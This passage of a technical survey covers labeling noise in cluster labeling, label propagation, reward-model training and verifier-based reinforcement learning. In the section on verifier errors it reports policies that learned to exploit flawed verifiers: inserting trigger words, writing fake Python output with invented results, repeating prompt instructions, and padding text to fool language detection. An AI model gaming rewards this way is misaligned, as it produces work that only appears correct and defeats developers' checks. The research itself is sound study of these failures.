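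Ruth Urner, Sharon Wulff and Shai Ben-David use a stricter test in *PLAL* (2013). Their procedure also works down a tree of clusters. In each cluster, a person labels a random sample. If all the labels agree, the whole cluster gets that label; otherwise, the procedure moves on to the smaller clusters below.

The sample size determines what this test can guarantee. If 5% of a large cluster belongs to the other class, the chance that q random labels all agree is about 0.95^q, which drops below 5% only when q reaches 59. (The full procedure needs larger samples because it tests many clusters.) For the shop's 1,000 responses, 59 labels for each of 20 clusters would come to 1,180, more than it takes to label every response. For a million responses in 20 clusters, the same 1,180 labels would cover only about 0.1% of the responses. Small samples often miss the minority class. Someone who reads five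 random responses from the mixed cluster in the first section, with forty store-credit offers and ten refund promises, has a 31% chance of seeing only good ones.

How many labels the procedure needs depends on a smoothness condition. Let φ(λ) be the share of items that have an item of the other class within distance λ. These are the boundary cases at that scale. Consider a level of the tree where no cluster is wider than λ. Any item in a mixed cluster has an item of the other class within λ, so at most a share φ(λ) of the items can be in mixed clusters. For n items, this gives

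labels needed ≤ labels used down to that level + φ(λ) × n

The bound holds at every level, so its lowest value applies. If a clear gap separates the classes, φ(λ) is zero once λ is smaller than the gap, and every cluster narrower than the gap is perfectly pure.

Text embeddings can violate this condition because they may place an instruction very close to its opposite, as Frias found. Where small changes in wording reverse the correct label, φ(λ) stays high even at short distances, and the procedure requires separate labels for many items.

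Both guarantees assume that the person's labels are correct. If the person makes independent mistakes 10% of the time, the chance of 59 matching labels from a perfectly pure cluster is 0.2%. The PLAL procedure would keep dividing pure clusters, which wastes labels but makes the mistakes visible as disagreements. A person who misremembers the refund rule, however, would approve all 59 refund promises, and the cluster would pass the test immediately with the wrong label on every response.

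### Few large clusters or many pure ones

Dividing clusters raises purity but leaves fewer judgments for each cluster. Suppose the shop can have a person read about 100 of its 1,000 responses, and the person has an independent 10% chance of misjudging each one. Each cluster gets the label that the person gave to most of the responses read from it. The purity figures in this table are invented for illustration.

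| Clusters | Responses read per cluster | Purity | Chance that the cluster gets the wrong majority label | Share of all labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 90% | 4.4% | 13.5% |
| 33 | 3 | 95% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 98% | 11.6% | 13.1% |

Most of the wrong labels come from impurity when there are 20 clusters, and from misjudged clusters when there are 100, since each cluster's label depends on a single reading. The middle option is best here. Fewer clusters would be better if purity rose more slowly as the clusters shrank, and more would be better if the reader were more careful.

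These figures assume independent mistakes. Extra readings don't help someone who misremembers the refund rule.

Dasgupta and Hsu's result has a similar trade-off. Ignoring constants and tree depth, 20 clusters with an error of 10% need 20/0.1 = 200 labels, while 100 clusters with an error of 2% need 100/0.02 = 5,000, or 25 times as many labels for one-fifth of the error.

Labels also hardly spread when the links between items are very strict. Pukdee and colleagues gave label propagation 100 correct labels in each of several datasets and linked only items that were close together. It labeled 12% of a set of YouTube comments, 9% of a set of text messages, and under 2% of a set of texts about chemicals and diseases, including the items that already had labels. Adding votes from labeling functions raised coverage of the YouTube comments to about 90%. Spreading those votes between similar comments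 also raised accuracy, from 76% with a standard label model to 90% with the best propagation method, if comments without a label count as half right.

### Experiments with wrong starting labels

The number of labels matters as much in experiments as in theory. In *Analysis of label noise in graph-based semi-supervised learning*, Afonso and Berton (2020) tested four graph methods on four datasets, each with 1,500 items in two classes. They labeled between 1% and 10% of the items, flipped up to 35% of those labels at random, and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. Their graphs linked two items only if each was among the other's 15 nearest neighbors.

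One dataset consists of artificial images of the digit 1, which vary smoothly in features such as position, angle and thickness. With 150 labels, Zhu's clamped algorithm classified 96.6% of items correctly when all the labels were right and 91.7% when a fifth were wrong. With 15 labels, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 74.3%. The same rate of wrong labels thus cost about five percentage points with 150 labels and nearly thirteen with 15. (A 5% error rate made no difference with 15 labels, but only because 5% of so few labels rounds down to no errors.)

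Giving the original labels less weight reduced the damage from wrong ones. Afonso and Berton also tested a method without clamping, in which one setting controls how much an item's score depends on its neighbors versus its original label. With 150 labels, a fifth of them wrong, accuracy was 91.6% when neighbors had 90% of the weight and 81.4% when they had 10%.

Laplacian Eigenmaps did better with few labels. It limits the scores to combinations of broad patterns across the graph, so one wrong label can't easily create an isolated patch of wrong scores. With 15 labels, a fifth of them wrong, it reached 86.8% on the digit images. Afonso and Berton suggest that where clusters match the classes, a majority vote within each cluster may be the best defense against wrong labels.

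That defense depends on having several labels per cluster. Another of their datasets contains photographs of 24 objects from many angles, sorted into two classes. With 15 labels, at least nine of the objects have no label. The clamped algorithm reached only 64.6% accuracy with 15 labels, even when they were all correct, compared with 87.1% with 150. Laplacian Eigenmaps did worse, at 53.8%, barely above chance, because it relies on broad patterns, which are a poor fit for a dataset of many small groups.

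When every item has its own noisy label, propagation can tolerate far more errors. Bai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Semi-supervised Learning for Data Labeling and Quality Evaluation*, corrupted image labels at random and then let each image repeatedly average the labels of similar images. When fewer than 80% of labels were wrong, propagation quickly reduced the share of wrong labels. At 90%, it made the labels worse. With half the training labels wrong, the method correctly classified 97.4% of images on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 98.5% for a nearest-neighbor classifier using the same embeddings and correct labels.

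The 80% figure depends on having many classes, so it doesn't carry over to good-or-bad judgments, which have only two. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, an 80% error rate leaves 20% of labels on the correct class and about 9% on each of the others, so the correct class is still the most common label. Ten classes become equally common only when the error rate reaches 90%, while two classes do so at 50%.

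Even with many classes, the limit is much lower if the errors in a class all favor the same wrong class. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of error on Cora, a citation network of scientific papers in seven subjects. Uniform errors spread evenly over the six wrong subjects, while "flip" errors always replace a given subject with the same similar one. Their method combines label propagation with a graph that it rebuilds to link papers on the same subject. At a 20% error rate, accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of error, about 85%. At 60%, it was 78.9% with uniform errors and 46.6% with flip errors. The vote again explains the difference, because the correct subject keeps 40% of the labels under uniform errors and each wrong one gets 10%, but under flip errors a single wrong subject gets 60%.

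When Cheng and colleagues kept 10% of the labels correct and marked them as trusted for the method, accuracy with 60% flip errors on the rest rose from 46.6% to 82.5%. For group-level feedback, the equivalent would be a set of responses spread across the clusters, each checked individually by someone who knows the refund rule.

### One label for a whole class

The experiments closest to group-level feedback start with very few labels, all of them correct. In *ReLaB* (Reliable Label Bootstrapping), Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2020) computed embeddings for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and spread a handful of labels to all of them. With one label per class, an average of 38% of the propagated labels were wrong. The error rate fell to 17% with four labels per class and 14% with ten.

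The quality of the embeddings mattered more than the number of labels. With four labels per class, the share of wrong labels ranged from 17% with the best embeddings to 78% with the worst. Bai and colleagues later used a stronger model pretrained on other images and classified 97% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with 50 labels in total. Better embeddings make visual classes easier to separate, but these results are weaker evidence about text, where a response can closely resemble its opposite.

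Propagated errors are hard to find because the mislabeled images tend to look like the labeled images their labels came from, as Albert and colleagues point out. A cat mislabeled "dog" probably resembles the labeled dog. The errors are therefore consistent with each other, as they are in a misjudged cluster.

ReLaB tries to filter out wrong propagated labels. It trains a network on all the propagated labels, averages each image's loss over the last 30 passes through the data, and keeps the images with the lowest loss in each class. Starting from four labels per class on CIFAR-10, it kept 50 images per class, and only 0.6% of their labels were wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, 45% of the propagated labels were wrong before filtering. Among the 25 images per class that ReLaB kept, 25% of the labels were still wrong, even though four of the 25 were the original correct ones.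 The filter worked much better on CIFAR-10, where more of the propagated labels were already right.

Where the filter did work, discarding most of the labels improved accuracy. A network trained on all the propagated CIFAR-10 labels misclassified 22.6% of test images. Keeping 500 labels, treating the other images as unlabeled, and using a training method designed for partly labeled data reduced this to 6.7%.

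Albert and colleagues also tested how much the choice of labeled image in each class affects accuracy. They started from three sets of ten correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, one per class, which other researchers had ranked by how typical they were. The final classifier misclassified 8.5% of test images with the most typical set, 22% with the middle set, and 78% with the least typical set, close to the 90% expected from guessing.

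## Experiments that plant wrong labels in reward-model training

Researchers can measure how wrong labels affect a reward model by adding them on purpose. They take a dataset of comparisons, swap the preferred and rejected responses in some of them, train a reward model on the result, and test it on unaltered comparisons. Most choose which comparisons to swap at random, which *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes as a standard protocol. Random swaps reduce accuracy only a little, but swaps that follow a pattern can reduce it much more, depending on the pattern and on how the training handles suspicious labels.

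### Random flips lower confidence more than accuracy

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. Accuracy generally held up until the flip rate reached 30% to 40%.

These percentages make the models look a little better than they are, because guessing gets half of all comparisons right. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% would still keep 71% of that peak if it only guessed. The worst result, 79% of peak accuracy on the HH-RLHF dataset, may therefore be close to chance.

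The models' confidence changed much more, with predicted probabilities moving toward 50% as the flip rate rose. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 to 0.086 at a 30% flip rate. The smaller gap doesn't show that the model improved, because a model that gives every comparison a 50% probability has no gap and is useless.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured both effects on the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. The accuracy of a reward model with 86 million parameters fell by only 0.9 points at a 10% flip rate and 4.5 points at 30%. Its average margin, the amount by which the preferred response outscores the other, halved at a flip rate of about 16%. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the margin halved at about 33%. The flip formula predicts halving at about 20% for a two-point margin, so the smaller model's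 margin halved at a slightly lower flip rate than predicted and the larger model's at a higher one.

Random flips did not teach the models a reversed preference. At a 50% flip rate, the models made almost no confident correct predictions, but confident mistakes had not become more common.

However, the models relied more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of the labels were flipped. Even random errors can thus strengthen a systematic bias, probably because a reward model with weak evidence about quality relies more on features that are easy to detect.

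### Random replacements and small shifts on a seven-point scale

Some datasets record how strongly the annotator preferred a response. In HelpSteer2, labels run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better), with 0 for a tie. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these labels. Their method learns thresholds, the score gaps that separate one level of preference from the next.

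One experiment replaced some of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. A random draw does less damage than a flip because, if the correct label favors one response, the new label still favors it three times in seven. The new label favors the other response three times in seven and is a tie once in seven. The middle column of the table shows the replacements as flip rates, leaving out ties. The RewardBench benchmark tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

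| Labels replaced at random | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

Accuracy stayed well above chance even when more than a third of the preference labels were wrong, which agrees with the earlier results.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. This had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 84.6% when they shifted every label and between 80.8% and 82.9% when they shifted fewer. Accuracy did not fall steadily as they shifted more labels, so differences of three or four points may be due to chance, including the drop from 84.3% to 80.4% in the table.

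Despite the name, these errors are independent, because a separate coin toss decides the direction of each shift. They are also too small to reverse a preference, though they can turn a slight one into a tie. By contrast, when a labeler misjudges a whole cluster, +3 can become −3, and the labels on similar responses are wrong in the same direction.

Even a shift that always went one way would be milder than a flipped cluster, which changes the labels on one recognizable kind of response. Suppose an annotator always rates the first response one level too high. The reward model scores each response separately, with no information about which one the annotator saw first. If the order was random, the error favors no particular kind of response, so the model can't learn it as a preference.

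### Errors on close calls

People's mistakes are not spread evenly. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Sun and colleagues assume that mistakes become more likely as the true scores of two responses get closer. In their experiments, the chance of a correct label is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

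where the gap is the difference in true scores and β measures the annotator's skill. With β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Sun and colleagues simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to 38% and trained reward models on 40,000 comparisons from each. They then used the reward models to pick the best of 500 responses. When fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, Bradley-Terry models did better than a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier did better at higher error rates.

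In another test, they ranked ten responses to each prompt and built training pairs from the two in the middle. The resulting reward models often failed to pick better responses. Pairs made from the best and worst responses worked much better.

Under this formula, a label is wrong at most half the time, even when the margin is small. Wu also ran a harsher test, swapping all the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins. This nearly eliminated the average margin in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. The small model reversed 40% of its original preferences after the small-margin swaps, compared with 23% after the large-margin swaps and 20% after random ones.

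Wu's explanation, that a reward model learns mostly from close calls, is probably incomplete. A wrong label has the largest effect where the model was confidently right, so swapping the labels on easy calls should also do serious damage.

A boundary case can be easy to judge on its own. The response that offers store credit only in its last few words is much better than the plain refusals around it. A person who compared it directly with a refusal would probably choose correctly, and Sun and colleagues' formula would give a low error rate. Its label is wrong only because the labeler judged the cluster as a whole, so experiments on close calls are little help in understanding this kind of mistake.

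### Errors tied to features of the outputs

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied labeling errors that depend on what the labeler is comparing. They used six simulated robot tasks, three involving walking or running and three involving a robot arm. A program compared pairs of clips using the true reward, and the researchers then made 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of its labels wrong. They measured the trained policy's return, which is the total true reward it earns, so the results reflect both errors in the reward model and their effect on the policy.

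Most of the experiments used RIME, a training method that filters out labels that conflict strongly with the reward model's predictions. Li and colleagues repeated them with PEBBLE, which has no such filter. The table shows how often each kind of patterned error gave a lower average return than random errors at the same rate, out of 24 combinations of six tasks and four error rates. If patterned and random errors were equally harmful, the count would be about 12.

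| Comparisons that received wrong labels | With the filter (RIME) | Without a filter (PEBBLE) |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that differ greatly in joint force or arm movement | 9 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Clips that look alike | 18 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Clips with close predicted scores | 19 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Clips that look alike and have close scores | 20 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

Most patterned errors were worse than random ones when the filter was used, but not without it. This suggests that the filter removed random errors well and patterned ones much less well. In a task where the arm presses a button, with 30% of labels wrong, the filter raised the return from 259 to 2,782 when the errors were random, but only from 744 to 1,306 when they fell on similar clips.

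Errors tied to joint force were an exception. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to treat every comparison with a large difference in force as unreliable. Learning to filter out the errors would be harder in a misjudged cluster, where the reward model soon learns to predict the wrong labels. In a test close to that situation, the researchers put wrong labels on comparisons where the reward model already leaned toward the wrong answer. The filtered method did worse than with random errors in 19 of 24 cases.

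The damage varied greatly by task. In HalfCheetah, a running task, with 40% of comparisons mislabeled, the return was 2 when all the errors fell on comparisons with close predicted scores and 309 when the errors were random. Across eight kinds of patterned error, returns were lower than with random errors in 30 of 32 cases in HalfCheetah, but in only 11 of 32 in the Walker task. Each return is an average of five runs that often differed widely, so the counts are more reliable than any single comparison of returns.

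One combination, which targeted clips that differed in joint force and had close predicted scores, was worse than random errors in all 12 walking and running cases with the filter and in 11 of 12 without it. However, Li and colleagues chose the balance between the two conditions separately for each task and error rate, which probably made the combination look worse than a fixed balance would have.

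Errors on similar clips can also do little harm. Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model to compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The model was wrong 46% of the time, yet the policy trained on its labels reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 for random errors at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical pictures, where the choice hardly mattered. In a harder task, where a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal, vision-language models of three sizes were wrong on 30% to 46% of comparisons, and none produced a policy that solved the task.

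The researchers also tried a simple remedy in the Walker task. They knew that the errors fell on similar clips, so they trained only on the comparisons least likely to be affected. This remedy consistently beat the filter alone when they also knew the error rate. Developers who label clusters know which outputs share a judgment but not which judgments are wrong.

These results don't carry over directly to clusters, because the wrong labels fall on different comparisons. Li and colleagues' similarity errors misrank two clips that look alike, and such clips often deserve similar scores. Ranking clusters produces no comparisons within a cluster, so a mistake misranks a whole group of similar outputs against outputs that may be very different, such as refund promises against offers of store credit.

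### Reward models trained on simple rules

Weak supervision also gives a reward model many labels that are wrong for the same reason. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses labeling functions that choose between two responses by simple features. One picks the longer response, and others are based on readability, variety of vocabulary, positive tone, the number of figures, certain phrases, or offensive words.

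On HH-RLHF, where people chose the preferred responses, each of the nine rules matched the human choice in 52% to 60% of the comparisons it voted on. The most accurate rule, which checked for offensive words, voted on only 1.3% of comparisons. A label model that combined the rules' votes was right on 53% of the remaining data, barely better than guessing. On a dataset labeled by GPT-4, the rule that counts figures was right 72% of the time and the label model 64%.

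These rules can't check whether an answer is correct. For a request to find the year Nebraska joined the union, the label model ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer, "1867".

Hauptvogel and colleagues kept a small share of the original labels, added the rule-based labels in which the label model was most confident, and trained reward models on both. The extra labels helped most when there were few original ones:

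- **HH-RLHF:** With 7,236 or more original labels, the extra labels did not help. With 1,448, adding 1,051 raised the F1 score from 53.1 to 54.1, and adding more made it worse.
- **UltraFeedback:** With 2,419 original labels, adding about 1,900 raised the score from 61.3 to 63.4. Adding 21,242 lowered it to 59.3.
- **MT-Bench:** With 989 original labels, adding 16,522 on newly generated responses raised the score from 71.2 to 78.2.

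The researchers picked the best results using the same test data that produced the scores, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The MT-Bench gain is large, but the test set had only 386 comparisons and came from a dataset where the length rule was right 70% of the time. A reward model that had only learned to prefer long responses would do well on that test, so the result does not show that the model learned to recognize better answers.

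The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from shared errors, because the added labels were also much less accurate than the original ones. Separating the two effects would require adding equally inaccurate labels with independent errors.

### The missing comparison: flipping whole clusters

None of these experiments flips the preference labels of whole clusters and compares the result with that of flipping the same number of labels at random. Wu and Li and colleagues come closest, but they chose which labels to corrupt based on the two outputs in each comparison, not on the clusters those outputs came from.

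The shop's 1,000 responses would be enough for a direct test. Ranking every pair of the 20 clusters takes 190 judgments and produces 475,000 comparisons. Researchers could train reward models on three versions of this dataset, each with exactly 10% of its labels wrong:

1. Flip 47,500 comparisons chosen at random.
2. Choose 19 of the 190 cluster rankings at random and flip all 2,500 comparisons from each.
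3. Choose one cluster and flip every comparison from the 19 rankings that include it.

In the second version, a typical cluster has about two wrong rankings and 17 right ones. Because the reward model must fit them all with one score per response, the correct rankings should limit the damage. In the third version, every ranking of the chosen cluster is wrong. This could happen if a labeler misremembers the refund rule and puts refund promises above every better answer. The damage should be greatest when the chosen cluster is the best or the worst, so the researchers would need to repeat the test with each cluster.

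A reward model that learned every wrong label in the third version would still rank 90% of similar test comparisons correctly, but it could be confidently wrong about one entire kind of response. The experiment should therefore also report accuracy and confidence separately for new responses that resemble the flipped cluster. Repeating it with less pure clusters would show how much harm comes from mixed groups and how much from mistaken judgments.

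## Experiments that carry wrong rewards into reinforcement learning

Policy training can turn a reward model's rare mistakes into common ones, so the model's accuracy is not enough to predict what a policy will learn from it.

Most experiments on this problem use a verifier, a program or model that marks each output as right or wrong and so supplies the reward. Developers use verifiers to train models on mathematics and programming, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Researchers can plant errors in an accurate verifier, train a policy on the faulty version, and use the accurate one to measure how well the policy performs. A verifier can err by rewarding a bad output (a false positive) or rejecting a good one (a false negative).

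### How GRPO treats eight outputs

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each output against others for the same prompt. The policy writes several outputs to a prompt, the verifier gives each one a reward r, and GRPO computes each output's advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

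As in RLHF, a positive advantage makes an output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A group in GRPO is all the outputs for one prompt, however different they are, so it may contain outputs from several clusters.

Suppose the shop's chatbot writes eight responses to the customer with the unworn shoes. Four correctly offer store credit, two promise a refund, and two refuse any return. The table shows the advantage of each response under four sets of labels.

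| Labels | Store credit (4) | Refund promise (2) | Refusal (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| All eight marked good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight inverted | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Refund promises wrongly marked good | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

When all eight responses get the same label, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. A single judgment that covers all the outputs to a prompt therefore provides no training signal, whether it is right or wrong. Inverting the labels reverses the sign of every advantage, which pushes the policy in the opposite direction from the one correct labels would.

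In the last row, refund promises gain as much as correct answers. The policy soon stops refusing. All its responses then earn a reward of 1, so the advantages drop to zero and nothing discourages the refund promises. A misjudged cluster has this effect whenever it contains some but not all of the responses to a prompt.

### Random errors and the number J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that make independent mistakes. They describe such a verifier with one number:

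J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J is the difference between the chances that a good output and a bad output get a reward. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that assigns rewards at random. If both error rates equal e, then J = 1 − 2e, which is also the factor by which random flips shrink a preference.

Rad and colleagues model a policy that chooses among a few recurring ways of answering a prompt, some good and some bad. In the simplest version, the share p of bad outputs changes at a rate proportional to

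−(J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign. When J is positive, the bad share shrinks toward zero, however slowly. When J is zero, it has no tendency to move either way, and when J is negative, it grows until nearly every output is bad.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight outputs per problem. They flipped the verdict on each output independently and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first try.

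| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive J would eventually reach the same accuracy, but training stopped after 1,410 steps, too early to tell. That prediction applies only when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. RLHF normally has such a penalty, and the theory then predicts that the policy settles at a share of bad outputs that depends on J, so random errors permanently lower accuracy.

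False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, which the formula may explain. When only 12.8% of outputs are good, σ is about 0.44 with a false-positive rate of 70% and about 0.19 with a false-negative rate of 70%. By the formula, training should start about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

When a verifier's errors follow a pattern rather than occurring at random, a policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) introduced such errors into a task where the model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. At each step, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems.

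They compared random errors with four systematic ones:

- The verifier rejects right answers that contain a LaTeX marker for displayed equations, or, in another version, right answers that lack it.
- It rejects right answers written in English.
- It accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one.
- It accepts any output that contains a chosen word, either "Certainly" or "python".

The table shows how often the trained models got 500 new problems right on a single try.

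| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
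| Accepts outputs with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts outputs with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into three patterns. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused a *delay*. When the verifier rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned normally. Rejecting correct answers in English caused only a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Some delayed OLMo runs still ended 9 to 14 points behind, so a delay can lower final performance when training has a fixed length.

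Accepting near misses or "Certainly" caused a *plateau*. With near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. Nearly all the rewards in a group were then the same, so the advantages disappeared and training stalled. Much the same would happen with the eight shop responses once the model stopped refusing.

The word "python" caused a *collapse*. The policy began writing Python-like code followed by a made-up result, rather than just inserting the word into a normal solution. For the problem above, where the right answer is 79.637, one such output gave about −33.05.

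Rewarding these outputs can destroy a skill. Suppose a group contains two outputs with made-up Python results and six ordinary attempts, only one of which is right. The verifier rewards the right answer and both Python outputs. Each of these three gets an advantage of +1.29, while the five failed attempts get −0.77, so the six ordinary attempts average −0.43. Because the policy can produce made-up Python results more reliably than right answers, training moves it away from the kind of work that sometimes leads to right answers.

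The patterns were stable across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a model with 32 billion parameters, but they depended on the starting policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word had no effect on it. But it could already produce nearly right answers, and rewarding them made it collapse for most of the thresholds tested.

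### Conditional advantage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python" with a measure they call conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage using the accurate verifier, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger. Suppose four of eight outputs are right, so each right output has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears in three right outputs and one wrong one then has a conditional advantage of +0.5, which becomes −0.5 if it appears in one right output and three wrong ones.

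They then trained 51 copies of OLMo3-7B, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the starting model's outputs. Four examples show the main pattern:

| Trigger | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
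| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, because the policy learned them along with correct reasoning. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how often the phrase appeared. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the policy learned to solve problems without it. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat those instructions over and over without giving an answer.

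Errors that are hard to exploit act more like random noise. When the verifier accepted any output within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. Ranges near the natural length of the policy's outputs did more damage.

### Why the initial error rate was misleading

Because the error rate is measured on the policy's current outputs, a systematic error's rate changes as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it, while the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training. The policy still learned in the English-language test, even though the verifier initially rejected nearly every right answer, but it collapsed in the "python" test, where the false-positive rate began very low.

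Fewer errors at the start could even lead to a worse result. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the right answer or only those below it. This reduced the initial number of false positives, but the policies did worse than with the full range, especially OLMo. They attribute this to one-sided errors consistently pushing the policy to overestimate or underestimate, while errors on both sides don't favor either direction.

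J has the same weakness as the error rate. In the group with two Python outputs, the verifier accepts the only right answer and two of the seven wrong ones, so J is 0.71. If the errors were random, that value would predict steady learning, but ordinary attempts at the problem become less likely. If the policy later fills every output with the trigger, the verifier accepts everything and J drops to zero, but by then the policy may have lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

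The damage to training also depended on how consistently the verifier made the error. When it accepted outputs with "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error and learned almost normally.

### Flipping a whole group or a single output

Shared errors can be less harmful than independent ones if they cover all the outputs to a prompt and change each time training returns to that prompt. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, using 374 short programming problems. Each problem has three unit tests, which are small checks that run the program, and the reward is the share of tests passed. The policy wrote 16 programs for each problem.

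In their main form of group noise, a random draw each time a problem came up determined whether they flipped every test result for all 16 programs or none. They compared this with three other ways of flipping results, all at a rate of 10%. The table shows the average reward on 90 other problems at the end of training, measured with the correct tests.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
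| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for all programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's result for all programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Both forms of group noise did less damage than the two forms applied to each program separately. The ranking is tentative because the results after the first two rows are averages of only one or two runs.

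GRPO training can survive group noise because flipping a whole group only reverses the sign of its advantages. If each group is flipped with probability p, advantages of A average to (1 − 2p)A. At 10% noise, the average still points in the right direction, with 80% of its normal strength. A few training rules create exceptions to this formula. For example, the researchers never flipped the penalty for failing to produce any code, so some useful signal remained even at 50% noise, where the formula gives zero.

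This doesn't explain why flipping single programs was worse, since that also reduces the average reward gap to 80%. Part of the reason is probably that single flips still affect training once the policy solves a problem every time. At that point, flipping all 16 results changes every reward from 1 to 0, which leaves the advantages at zero. Flipping each result with a 10% chance marks at least one correct program wrong in 81% of groups. If exactly one is marked wrong, its advantage is about −3.9, which pushes the policy strongly away from a correct solution.

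Plesner and colleagues also increased the rate of whole-group noise for Qwen3 8B. The reward, averaged over two late measurements, was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 at 20%, 0.870 at 30%, 0.806 at 40% and 0.355 at 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a small loss remains possible.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, define group noise similarly, flipping rewards by question so that a flip affects every output for that question. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that doesn't compare outputs within a group as GRPO does. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 mathematics test with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared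 with 75.9% without flips. The survey also reports that the model didn't learn at 50%, and that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4.

Some of Qwen's apparent tolerance of wrong rewards may come from test problems in its training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but eventually lowered Llama's. Gupta and Joshi report that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

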